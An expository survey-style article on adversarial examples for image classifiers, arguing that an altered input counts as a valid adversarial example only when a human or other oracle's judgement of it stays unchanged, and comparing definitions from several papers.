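# When an Altered Input Has Really Changed: The Oracle's Judgement as a Test for Valid Adversarial Examples

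## Adversarial examples and the question of which ones count

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs. A researcher takes a picture that an image-recognition program labels correctly and adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and the program then labels it as something else. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in their survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, say such inputs are worth studying because attackers might exploit them and because they expose a fragility that could keep the models out of some uses. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also starts from the observation that two pictures can look identical to the human eye and still get different outputs from the same network.

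Whether an altered input counts as an adversarial example depends on whether the model's answer to it is wrong. A picture of a panda with invisible noise added is still a picture of a panda, so any other answer is a mistake. But some alterations turn a picture into a picture of something else, and the model may then be right to change its answer.

### Classifiers, labels and perturbations

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. The class it returns is its output, and the correct class is the input's label. Many experiments in this field use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose classes are 0 to 9. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 rows of 28), and each pixel is a number between 0 for no ink and 1 for full ink. An MNIST classifier is therefore a function from lists of 784 numbers to the ten digits. ImageNet, a collection of photographs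 with 1,000 classes, works the same way, but each photograph is a far longer list of numbers.

Developers train this function rather than write it by hand. They start with a large collection of labelled images, and no images outside the collection have labels. A training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a quantity that is high when the outputs are far from the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on other labelled images that they kept out of training.

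A perturbation is a change to an input. If x is the original input and r is the list of changes, with one number per pixel, the altered input is x' = x + r. Most researchers allow only "small" changes, so they need a way to measure the size of r.

### Three measures of size

A norm is a formula for the size of an alteration. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used norms. If an image of four pixels with values 0.0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 is altered to 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, the changes are +0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0.

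- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, by however much. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. Here it is 0.4.

A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change a test allows, measured by the tester's chosen norm. The choice of norm matters as much as the number. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change every pixel in the image by up to 0.1. An L0 budget of 20 lets the attacker change up to twenty pixels by any amount, even from blank to solid ink. Carlini and Wagner use the L0, L2 and L∞ norms because earlier work did, and they concede that none is a perfect measure of how similar two images look to a person.

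### How researchers found them

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the term "adversarial example". Serban and colleagues trace the first publications to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple e-mail filters by editing the messages. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a general method. Its targets included detectors of malicious PDF files, which score each file and flag it if the score is high enough. The attack computes which changes to the file would lower the score fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats, staying within a set distance of the original file.

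Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found the effect in the deep networks that had recently become the best image classifiers. They had expected these networks to be stable under small changes, reasoning that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". To test this, they picked an image and an incorrect class, then searched for the smallest perturbation, in L2 norm, that made the network output that class. An exact search is too hard, so they used an approximate one. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. In one figure, the network classifies altered images of various subjects as "ostrich".

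Whether a perturbation causes errors depends far more on its direction than on its size. For one small network trained on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on the training images to zero with chosen perturbations that averaged about 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. In another comparison, they added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Many of the images altered by chosen perturbations also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data.

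*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave enough like one to share its weakness. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε will raise it where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the total the same way. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the shift is 7.84 when ε and m are both 0.1, though no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm of the change stays at ε.

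Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, follows directly. It computes, for each pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises it:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each pixel. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, made a leading network change its label for an ImageNet photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the picture. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a simpler model that only had to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

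At ε = 0.25, the perturbation is visible as a grey speckle over the digit. Goodfellow and colleagues still counted the new outputs as errors, arguing that an MNIST pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the speckled digits without difficulty. Their defence depends on what people see in the altered image, and only indirectly on the size of ε.

### A 3 that stays a 3, and a 3 that becomes a 5

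Those error rates would be meaningless if the perturbations had changed the digits themselves. An altered image is new and nobody has labelled it, so experimenters usually assume that the starting image's label still holds. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* includes both an unqualified version of this assumption and a cautious one, that tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also presents it as an assumption.

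Some alterations to a handwritten 3 leave it a 3, while others turn it into a different digit. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 lays a light speckle over the whole image, but the figure is still a 3. Erasing ink in one place and adding it in another, with the background left clean, can turn the 3 into a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this to an MNIST 3 by changing only 20 pixels (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). The table gives the sizes of the two alterations, assuming that each of the 20 pixels goes all the way from blank to ink or back.

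| Alteration of the 3 | Pixels changed (L0) | Overall size (L2) | Largest single change (L∞) | Right answer | Model outputs "5" | Model outputs "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle over the whole image | 784 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3 | wrong | right |
| A few strokes redrawn | 20 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5 | right | wrong |

The model's outputs alone do not distinguish the two rows. If the output changes from "3" to "5" in both, the model has still erred in only one of them. The sizes of the alterations do not help much either, since the harmless speckle is larger by pixel count and L2 but smaller by L∞.

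A tester who marks every changed output as an error will therefore penalise some correct answers. The same tester will also give credit to a model that still outputs "3" for a figure that has been altered into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues found this behaviour in models trained to resist small perturbations. They call an altered input an invariance adversarial example when its right answer has changed but the model's output has not.

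The same difficulty arises beyond digits. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) gives the example of a sentence on the border between two sentiments. A small edit can change its meaning, and a model that then changes its output is correct. In computer security, the attacker also has an interest in preserving the meaning. Biggio and colleagues remark that a spammer may have to limit the number of words he changes for this reason. If he edits the message until it no longer advertises anything, the filter may well let it through, and would be correct to do so.

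Definitions of the term assume all this without settling it. *SoK* (2024) defines an adversarial example by the "incorrect answer" that it triggers. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that the field has no standard definition, and prefers to count any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. His definition doesn't require the alteration to be small, or even require a starting input. That seems reasonable for real attackers, who have no reason to limit the size of their changes. It also means that one can no longer infer the right answer by assuming that the input has barely changed.

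### The oracle

The source of the right answer is usually called an oracle. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) define an oracle as a decision process that generates the true labels for a particular task. They complain that earlier definitions had overlooked it. For recognising images, they say, the oracle is often a group of human annotators. For malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual computer that opens the file and records whether it does any harm. An oracle is specific to a task. People may give the same answer for two images when asked which digit each shows, but tell them apart at once when asked which is the cleaner scan. The letter O stands for the oracle, and O(x) for its judgement on the input x.

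In software engineering, an oracle plays the same role as it does in the study of adversarial examples. A test oracle is a source of correct outputs, such as a specification, a second program or a person, which the tester compares with the outputs of the program under test. Engineers call the difficulty of getting correct outputs the "oracle problem". A software tester can often fall back on a written specification, but there is no written specification of what makes a squiggle a 3. In cryptography, by contrast, an oracle is a black box that answers an attacker's queries. A decryption oracle, for example, returns the plain text of coded messages sent to it. Cryptographers use oracles to describe how much an attacker can learn from queries, not to check another system's answers.

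An oracle can sort alterations by judging both the starting input and the altered input. By this criterion, an alteration is a qualitative change if and only if the two judgements differ. Otherwise it is a nuisance change, however large or conspicuous. A valid adversarial example is then an altered input that a model gets wrong, although the model was right about the starting input and the oracle's judgement has not changed. If a model outputs "5" for both the speckled 3 and the redrawn 3, only the speckled one is a valid adversarial example, because anyone would read the redrawn one as "5" too.

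## What it means for the oracle's judgement to change

When Wang and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2016, they found that most definitions of an adversarial example required the model f to give different outputs for the original input x and the altered input x', f(x') ≠ f(x), and the distance between x and x' to be below a budget ε. The speckled 3 and the redrawn 3 can both meet these conditions, the first with an L∞ budget and the second with an L0 budget, so the conditions do not distinguish them.

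### Adding the oracle to the definition

Wang and colleagues kept the first condition, changed the second and added a third:

- f(x) ≠ f(x'): the model's output changes.
- d(g(x), g(x')) < δ: the two inputs are close in the features that the oracle uses.
- O(x) = O(x'): the oracle's judgement stays the same.

Here g is the step in which the oracle picks out the features it needs for the task, d is a distance between two sets of features, and δ is a small limit. A person deciding whether a digit is a 0 doesn't need the background pixels, so g can produce almost the same features for two images with very different backgrounds. Wang and colleagues support this account with research on the visual cortex, which processes an image in stages and seems to classify it at the last one. But nobody can compute g for a person, so a tester cannot check the second condition directly.

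Without the closeness condition, any two 3s from a test set would qualify as x and x' if the model classified one correctly and the other incorrectly, even though nobody had altered either. But closeness cannot replace the third condition. Wang and colleagues argue that it can if the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, because two inputs that are close in g then have the same label with probability 1. They add that most earlier studies had silently assumed this. The assumption is doubtful near a border between classes, because a 4 whose top is almost closed is close to a 9 in the reader's features as well as in pixels.

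*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the alteration without mentioning the model. It calls a perturbation Δ "semantic" if O(x) ≠ O(x + Δ) and "nuisance" if O(x) = O(x + Δ), so a semantic perturbation is the same thing as a qualitative change. In the paper's toy example, every input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the right answer is the sphere that the point lies on. Rotating a point about the centre is a nuisance change, and moving it towards or away from the centre is a semantic one. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, a half-turn can move a point on the inner sphere a distance of 2 without changing the right answer, while a push of 0.3 straight outwards changes it.

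A push of only 0.1 would leave the point on neither sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues count this change as semantic too, but their oracle can return only the task's own classes, so it cannot classify such a point. Tramèr and colleagues use an oracle that returns either a class or ⊥, which marks an input as unlabelable. They also note that people agree on labels for many images that would never appear in a dataset such as MNIST, whose makers cleaned and standardised the digits. Altered inputs are often of this kind, so the oracle has to judge inputs unlike those in the dataset.

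Papers use different names for qualitative and nuisance changes. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses the plainest pair, "Oracle-Sensitive" for a qualitative change and "Oracle-Invariant" for a nuisance change.

### Four combinations of model and oracle

Suppose the model is right about the original input. Altering that input may change the model's output, the oracle's judgement, both, or neither.

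| | Model's output unchanged | Model's output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement unchanged (nuisance change) | Correct stability: the model is still right | Valid adversarial example: the model is now wrong |
| Judgement changed (qualitative change) | Invariance adversarial example: the model is now wrong | Warranted change: the model is right, if its new output matches the new judgement |

Attackers sometimes change the oracle's judgement without meaning to. According to *Adversarial Gain*, Jia and Liang surveyed people about the adversarial examples they had generated for a language task, and some respondents changed their answers too.

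How often an attack changes the oracle's judgement depends partly on the model under attack. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* analyses an artificial task with two classes. Each input has one strong feature that matches the label about 90% of the time, and many weak features that lean slightly towards the label but are mostly noise. The analysis assumes that the oracle judges by the strong feature. An ordinary classifier relies heavily on the weak features, so an attack on it shifts those and leaves the oracle's judgement unchanged. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attack has to alter that feature, which tends to change the oracle's judgement too. If real tasks resemble this one, checking results with an oracle matters most for successful attacks on the most robust models.

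### Three hard cases

The table assumes that the model classified the original input correctly. Suppose instead that it outputs "1" for a sloppily written 7, and that thickening the top stroke slightly changes the output to "7". The output has changed, the images are close and people judge both to be a 7, so all three of Wang and colleagues' conditions hold. The altered image therefore counts as an adversarial example, even though the model now classifies it correctly. Wang and colleagues mention perturbing a correctly classified sample in their text, but they left this requirement out of the formula. The omission matters more on harder tasks. The classifiers that Jacobsen and colleagues compared in 2018 got roughly 25% to 30% of ImageNet's validation photographs wrong, and the same problem could arise with any of those photographs as the starting input.

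The repair is to add the condition f(x) = O(x), as Tramèr and colleagues do, so that the model must be right about the original input. If the judgement then stays the same and the output changes, the new output must be wrong. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues instead required f(x') ≠ O(x'), that the model be wrong about the altered input. This also excludes the corrected 7, but it still admits an input that the model first takes for a "1" and then for a "2", when people read a 7 throughout. The model was already wrong, so the alteration only replaced one error with another. f(x) = O(x) is therefore the better condition for a test meant to find errors caused by alterations.

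With three or more classes, the oracle's and the model's answers can both change and still disagree. Suppose someone alters a picture of a cat until people see a dog, and the model's output goes from "cat" to "frog". The altered picture isn't a valid adversarial example, because the oracle's judgement has changed, and it isn't an invariance adversarial example, because the model's output has changed too, but the model is still wrong. With ten classes, only one of the nine possible new outputs is right, so a tester who sees both answers change must still check whether f(x') = O(x'). If it does, the model's change was warranted, and if not, one might call it a mismatched change. This can't happen with two classes if the model was right about the original picture, because both answers can only change to the other class.

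Finally, an alteration can leave the oracle unable to assign a class. Suppose someone blacks out a 3 entirely. O(x) was 3 and O(x') is ⊥, so the judgement has changed and, under a strict reading of the criterion, the alteration is qualitative. But if the model can output only the ten digits, every possible output differs from ⊥ and would be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues therefore want a classifier to agree with the oracle only where the oracle assigns a class, and their definition of an invariance adversarial example excludes inputs judged ⊥.

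Another option is to let the model reject inputs. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trace some errors to images that contain no digit, which a digit classifier must still label as a digit because it cannot reject them. Their system includes detectors that reject inputs unlike the normal ones. Once a model can reject inputs, rejection is the right answer to an input judged ⊥, and any class it outputs is an error. For a system that will receive blank or garbled inputs in use, this seems a fairer test than excluding them.

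With these repairs, a valid adversarial example for an ordinary classifier is one that satisfies

f(x) = O(x) = O(x') ≠ f(x')

and an invariance adversarial example is one that satisfies

f(x') = f(x) = O(x), where O(x') is neither O(x) nor ⊥.

The first line implicitly excludes inputs that the oracle cannot label. If O(x) = ⊥, a classifier that never outputs ⊥ cannot agree with the oracle about x. Because O(x') is the same as O(x), this also rules out O(x') = ⊥.

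*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses the same chain of conditions and adds a limit on size. It defines its oracle only for images that look realistic to people, so ⊥ never arises. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a compact version for two classes. Its ground-truth classifier g, which serves as the oracle, outputs −1 or +1 for the two classes and 0 for a "nonrelevant" input. The inequality g(x) · g(x') > 0 then ensures that the two judgements agree and that neither is 0. The textbook also notes that, because the model must be right on the unaltered input, a classifier that gets every input wrong has no adversarial examples. A count of adversarial examples is therefore of little use without the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

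The next table shows which of the hard cases each definition counts as an adversarial example of the changed-output kind. It includes the later version from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). That version requires the oracle's judgement to stay the same but drops the condition that the model be wrong about x'.

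| Definition | Output goes from wrong to right | Judgement: cat to dog; output: cat to frog | Altered input judged ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Counts | Does not count | No ⊥ in the definition |
| Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018 | Does not count | Counts | No ⊥ in the definition |
| Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019 | Counts | Does not count | No ⊥ in the definition |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Does not count | Counts, if within the budget | Counts, if the output changes within the budget |
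| *Mathematical theory of deep learning* | Does not count | Cannot arise with two classes | Does not count |
| Song and colleagues | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

Tramèr and colleagues put no condition on O(x') in their definition of this kind of example. They assume that a change within the budget preserves the judgement, but their paper aims to show that it often doesn't.

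### One error, several starting inputs

All these definitions concern two inputs, x and x', and the verdict on x' can depend on which x one pairs it with. Take a figure that people read as a 5 and for which the model outputs "3". It might have come from any of the following, all of which the model read correctly:

- a 5. The judgement has stayed the same and the output has changed, so the figure is a valid adversarial example.
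- a 3. The judgement has changed and the output hasn't, so the figure is an invariance adversarial example.
- an 8. Both have changed and they disagree, which is the cat, dog and frog case again.

Jacobsen and colleagues set out the first two possibilities in 2018 and conclude that the "key difference is the change of reference". The third follows in the same way. In all three, the model makes an error, f(x') ≠ O(x'), which we can establish without knowing where x' came from. Whether x' is a valid adversarial example also depends on the original input.

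If alterations can be of any size and the model gets at least one member of each class right, every error has a suitable starting input for each kind of failure. A budget limits the starting inputs to those nearby, so a tester who looks for only one kind of failure can miss errors. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this in their 2019 paper, using spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier computes a point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the coordinates. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points because those 10 coordinates usually contribute very little.

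Suppose a point on the outer sphere has 10 omitted coordinates with a combined length of 0.9. The other 490 then have a length of √(1.3² − 0.9²), or about 0.94, and the classifier puts the point on the inner sphere. Someone who starts from a correctly classified point on the outer sphere can reach this one without leaving that sphere. The classifier's output changes but the oracle's judgement doesn't, so the point is a valid adversarial example. Someone could also start from a point on the inner sphere with the same 490 coordinates and an omitted length of about 0.35. Stretching only the omitted part leads to the same outer point, which changes the oracle's judgement but not the classifier's output.

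The other two searches find nothing, because each ends on the inner sphere, where this classifier never misclassifies a point as too long. Someone who tested only for valid adversarial examples, and drew most starting points from the inner sphere, would therefore report that the classifier is nearly flawless. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, a classifier that gives the same output for every input. No alteration can change its output, so it has no valid adversarial examples, but it has invariance adversarial examples everywhere.

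The dependence on a starting input can also make an attack look more impressive than it is. Without a budget, nothing in the conditions requires x' to resemble x. Tramèr and colleagues point out that one can then produce an invariance adversarial example from an 8 by searching the dataset for a different digit that the model misreads as "8". They call this attack "trivial" and add a budget to exclude it.

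Song and colleagues, by contrast, do away with the starting input. Their "unrestricted" adversarial example is any image in the oracle's domain for which O(x) ≠ f(x). They trained an image generator to produce digits of a requested class, then searched its output for images that the classifier assigned to a different class. Because there was no starting label to carry over, they had to ask people. Five online workers judged each image by majority vote, with an "N/A" button for images that belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

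Song and colleagues tried this on two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small alterations. For the stronger of the two, no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause an error on more than 5.8% of the images. Of the generated digits that this classifier got wrong, people assigned 88.8% to the intended class. The two percentages measure different things, since the first is a share of dataset images open to attack and the second is a share of generated images that show the intended digit. Song and colleagues accept that the guarantee still holds, because it applies to pairs of images within a certain distance of each other and their generated images aren't part of any pair.

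Without the pair, we also lose the usual way to tell an adversarial example from an ordinary mistake. Meng and Chen exclude "normal" examples, which occur naturally in the task with non-negligible probability, so a naturally sloppy 7 that the classifier misreads is just a test error. *SoK* instead requires that someone crafted the input to cause the error, and it calls adversarial examples made from a benign sample "grounded". Both conditions concern how the input came about, not whether the model's answer is wrong.

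### Different pictures, identical outputs

The toy classifier on the spheres has a blind spot because its designers built one in. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) looked for the same kind of blind spot in trained image classifiers. These classifiers compute one score per class, called a logit, and pick the class with the highest score. The researchers asked how much of a picture they could change without changing any of the logits.

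They answered this with a network that can run backwards. An ordinary network discards information, so the image can't be recovered from its scores. Theirs turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first few numbers are the logits, 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet, and the classification depends only on those. To attack the network, they joined the logits from one image to the rest of the list from another, then ran the network in reverse to see what image would produce the combined list.

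The resulting image looked like the second picture, which had supplied the unused numbers, but its logits were exactly those of the first. One could thus replace a picture's subject with almost anything and leave all 1,000 ImageNet scores unchanged, which is a much stronger result than an unchanged label. Tramèr and colleagues' trivial attack doesn't work here, because a misclassified digit from the dataset would have the same label as the starting image but would be very unlikely to have the same full set of scores.

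The reversible network was about as accurate on ImageNet as some standard ones, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for one well-known design and 24.7% for another. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ImageNet network to check that the effect was not limited to the reversible one. The ordinary network can't run backwards, so they adjusted images over 3,000 small steps until its scores for them approximately matched its scores for another picture, and they found the same kind of failure.

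They don't report using a panel of judges for these images, so the claim that the subject has changed rests on the printed pictures. The change is plain enough there, though some of the pictures have coloured blotches. For MNIST, they also trained a second classifier on only the numbers that the first one didn't use. It got 0.34% of test digits wrong, against 0.39% for the first, so the unused numbers contained everything needed to tell the digits apart.

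Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use more features once it has found enough to predict the label. They tested this on altered versions of MNIST that contained an extra clue to the class. In one version, the clue was a single pixel whose position encoded the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but when they removed the pixel, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong. To a human reader, removing one pixel is clearly a nuisance change, so these errors are failures of sensitivity. The same reliance on the pixel would presumably also cause failures of invariance if someone left it in place and redrew the digit.

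As a remedy, they added a loss term that penalises class information in the unused numbers. After training on MNIST with the new loss, combining lists from two images changed a digit's style but no longer its identity, and a classifier trained on the unused numbers got 27.7% wrong. The improvement was partial on the single-pixel task, where the reversible network's error rate with the pixel removed fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

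### Large alterations that leave the output unchanged

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, also changes the picture while keeping the model's output the same, but he doesn't use a second picture. Attacks usually limit the size of the change, whereas his requires it to exceed a set L2 distance while the model keeps its original label. His program adjusts the image step by step to lower the loss for that label, and moves it away again whenever it gets too close to the original. Borji proposed such attacks in 2022, and by his account Nie and colleagues independently arrived at much the same formulation in 2025. Both papers assumed that people would no longer recognise the pictures.

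The 2026 study tests this, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The attacked model kept the original label for every image with close to 100% confidence, even when the alteration was as large as the image content itself. Five people then named what they saw, with "cannot tell" as an option. In the table, the row for other classes is the remainder after the two rows above it.

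| Size of alteration (L2) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the original class | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People give the original class | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People cannot tell | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| People give another class | 8% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 13% | 9% |
| People give the original class, with random noise of the same size instead | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

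Borji calls the model's output its "original, correct prediction" and the human figures accuracy, which treats the starting label as the right answer. If the people are the oracle, that label no longer applies to most of the heavily altered images. Their judgement of those images is ⊥, which is not an error, and the model is wrong to name a class, or at least has no right answer available. Most of these images are therefore not invariance adversarial examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them. Some of the moderately altered ones might be, since five of the 19 answers at each of sizes 5 and 8 named another class. But those numbers are small, and people sometimes named the wrong class for unaltered images too.

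With so few participants, the study supports little beyond the overall decline. People did about as badly with plain noise as with the attack, so the human data can't show that the attack harms recognition more, as Borji says. He also used other networks as stand-ins for people. A second CIFAR-10 classifier recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, but only 14.5% of those with random noise of equal size. On MNIST, a second network recognised 94% even at the largest alterations. If people would do as well, most of the alterations to the digits are nuisance changes and the model is right to keep its answer.

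A model trained against small alterations, with 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, was as vulnerable to this attack as an undefended one. The remaining option is a model that refuses unlabelable inputs, but this is also difficult. Detectors that rely on the model's confidence flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. A detector that compares the network's internal features with those of normal images flagged all of them, but it flagged none once Borji changed the attack to keep those features close to normal.

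## How an unchanged judgement differs from an invisible, natural or plausible change

People can see the grey speckle on an attacked digit and still read the digit correctly. But instead of an unchanged judgement, papers on adversarial examples often require that the alteration be invisible, or that the result look natural, arouse no suspicion or stay close in meaning to the original. Judges must answer a different question to test each of these requirements.

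### Four questions that are not the oracle's

For a handwritten digit, the oracle answers "Which digit is this?" once for the starting input and once for the altered one. The table lists the other questions, with inputs for which the questions have different answers.

| Requirement | Question to the judge | Meets the requirement, but the right answer has changed | Fails the requirement, but the right answer is the same |
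|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | "Can you tell these two pictures apart?" | A figure halfway between a 4 and a 9, altered too slightly for anyone to notice, though a panel's vote tips from "4" to "9" | A stop sign with a sticker on it |
| Natural | "Is this an unedited photograph?" | A photograph of a stop sign, seamlessly edited to show a speed-limit sign | A photograph of a bus, tinted purple |
| Unsuspicious | "Would you take this for an ordinary e-mail?" | An advertisement rewritten as a note from a colleague | An advertisement with its key words misspelt |
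| Close in meaning | "Do these two texts mean nearly the same thing?" | "The train leaves at 9.05" changed to "9.10", when the task is to find the departure time | A glowing hotel review swapped for a glowing film review, when the task is to tell praise from complaint |

Looking natural and arousing no suspicion are similar, but suspicion depends more on the setting. Street signs often have stickers and scratches, so a passer-by may ignore a sign that someone rating photographs would mark as altered.

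Invisibility comes closest to guaranteeing an unchanged judgement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call indistinguishable modifications "axiomatically content-preserving". This seems right for a clear picture and a human oracle, because someone who can't tell two pictures apart has no reason to label them differently, but it can't hold for every picture. Someone could turn a 3 into a 5 through a thousand alterations, each too small to notice. If an invisible alteration could never change the judgement, the final figure would still be judged a 3. So at least one step must change the judgement, presumably in the middle, where readers disagree and one person's change of mind can change the majority vote.

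An invisible change can also alter the judgement when the oracle isn't a person looking at the input. If a virtual machine judges whether a program is malicious, changing one byte of a large file may stop the program from working even though no human reader would notice the change. Even for pictures, "invisible" has no fixed meaning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people notice a difference depends on how long they look and how much they want to find one.

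### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues asked which of these requirements a real attacker would have to meet. They complain that papers on defences usually give the attacker a random starting input and allow only a small change to it, without naming any attacker who works under those rules. They distinguish five kinds of constraint, which the table lists with one scenario for each. The last column is an addition to their scheme.

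| Constraint | Who picks the starting point? | What the attacker must achieve | Scenario | Does checking the constraint need the oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | They found none | No, only a comparison of the two inputs |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | The input keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Yes, for both inputs |
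| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | A person would take it for a real input | An advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant | No, only a judge of suspicion |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | The input carries a required content or function | Spam and malicious software | Yes, for the final input |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | No |

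"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation. Attackers may benefit from being hard to notice, but they can usually settle for a more visible alteration or start from a different input. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, will happily accept a cropped picture or a wide border, because they are on the attacker's side and only want to follow the fight.

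The boxing example also shows that "content" can be narrower than the classifier's classes. A copyright detector has two possible answers, match or no match. If the pirate streamed a different protected film, the right answer would still be "match", so the oracle's judgement would be unchanged, but subscribers would not see the fight. To test for this, the oracle has to be asked whether the video shows that particular fight. Similarly, a spammer has more freedom if any advertisement will do than if a particular message has to get through. Gilmer and colleagues credit this distinction to earlier work on spam.

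An attacker with no constraints can still fail, and we need the oracle to tell when. Gilmer and colleagues equate an attacker's success with a labelling error, so someone has to know the right label. For the stolen phone, the right answer is "not the owner" whatever the thief holds up to the camera. The question put to the oracle must match the phone's task, which is to tell whether the owner is there. If the thief uses a lifelike mask of the owner, a panel shown the camera's pictures and asked whose face it is might well name the owner, and for the phone's task the panel would also be wrong.

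Altering a stop sign is the standard example of an attack on self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an attacker would bother to make the change subtle. The attacker could add stickers or scratches, put a bag over the sign, or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, so a model that no longer recognises it has made a mistake. But if a bag covers the sign and the task is to say which sign the picture shows, people would see no stop sign either, so their judgement has changed and "no stop sign" is the right output. The car may still drive straight through the junction, and better labelling would not prevent this because there was no labelling error. Gilmer and colleagues take such cases as a warning that research on adversarial examples may miss what matters for a system's security.

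They also tried an attack that only had to preserve the image's content. They used it on an MNIST digit classifier that had withstood many attacks limited to changes of 0.3 per pixel. They freely altered the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps away from any pixel with a value above 0.7. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were so large in every norm that a limit loose enough to allow them would also have allowed images of other digits. But the ink and its immediate surroundings stayed the same, so the oracle's judgement very likely did too.

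A cruder version drew a line at a random angle across the digit. It needed no knowledge of the classifier, and half the time it found an error within six tries. The lines are more likely to change the oracle's judgement, because an extra stroke can turn one digit into another. For example, a short bar at the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7. Gilmer and colleagues say they know of no obvious function that can determine whether a transformation preserves content. Without one, a tester has to ask a judge or rely on a rule of thumb like theirs about the background.

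### Adversarial examples without an original

If the attacker builds an input from nothing, there is no original to compare it with, so it makes no sense to ask whether an alteration is visible or whether the result is close in meaning to the original. One can still ask whether the input looks natural, whether it arouses suspicion and what it shows.

The unrestricted adversarial examples of Song and colleagues are of this kind. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) gives a simplified form of the search for them. If z is the list of random numbers from which the image generator draws a picture, and c is the requested class, the attacker looks for the z that minimises

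g′(GAN(z, c), c)

where GAN(z, c) is the picture and g′ is a quantity that is low when the classifier does not output c. The oracle appears in Song and colleagues' definition but not in this formula. The search treats c as the right answer because the attacker asked for a c, and this is safe only if the generator draws what it is told to. Theirs usually did, but not always.

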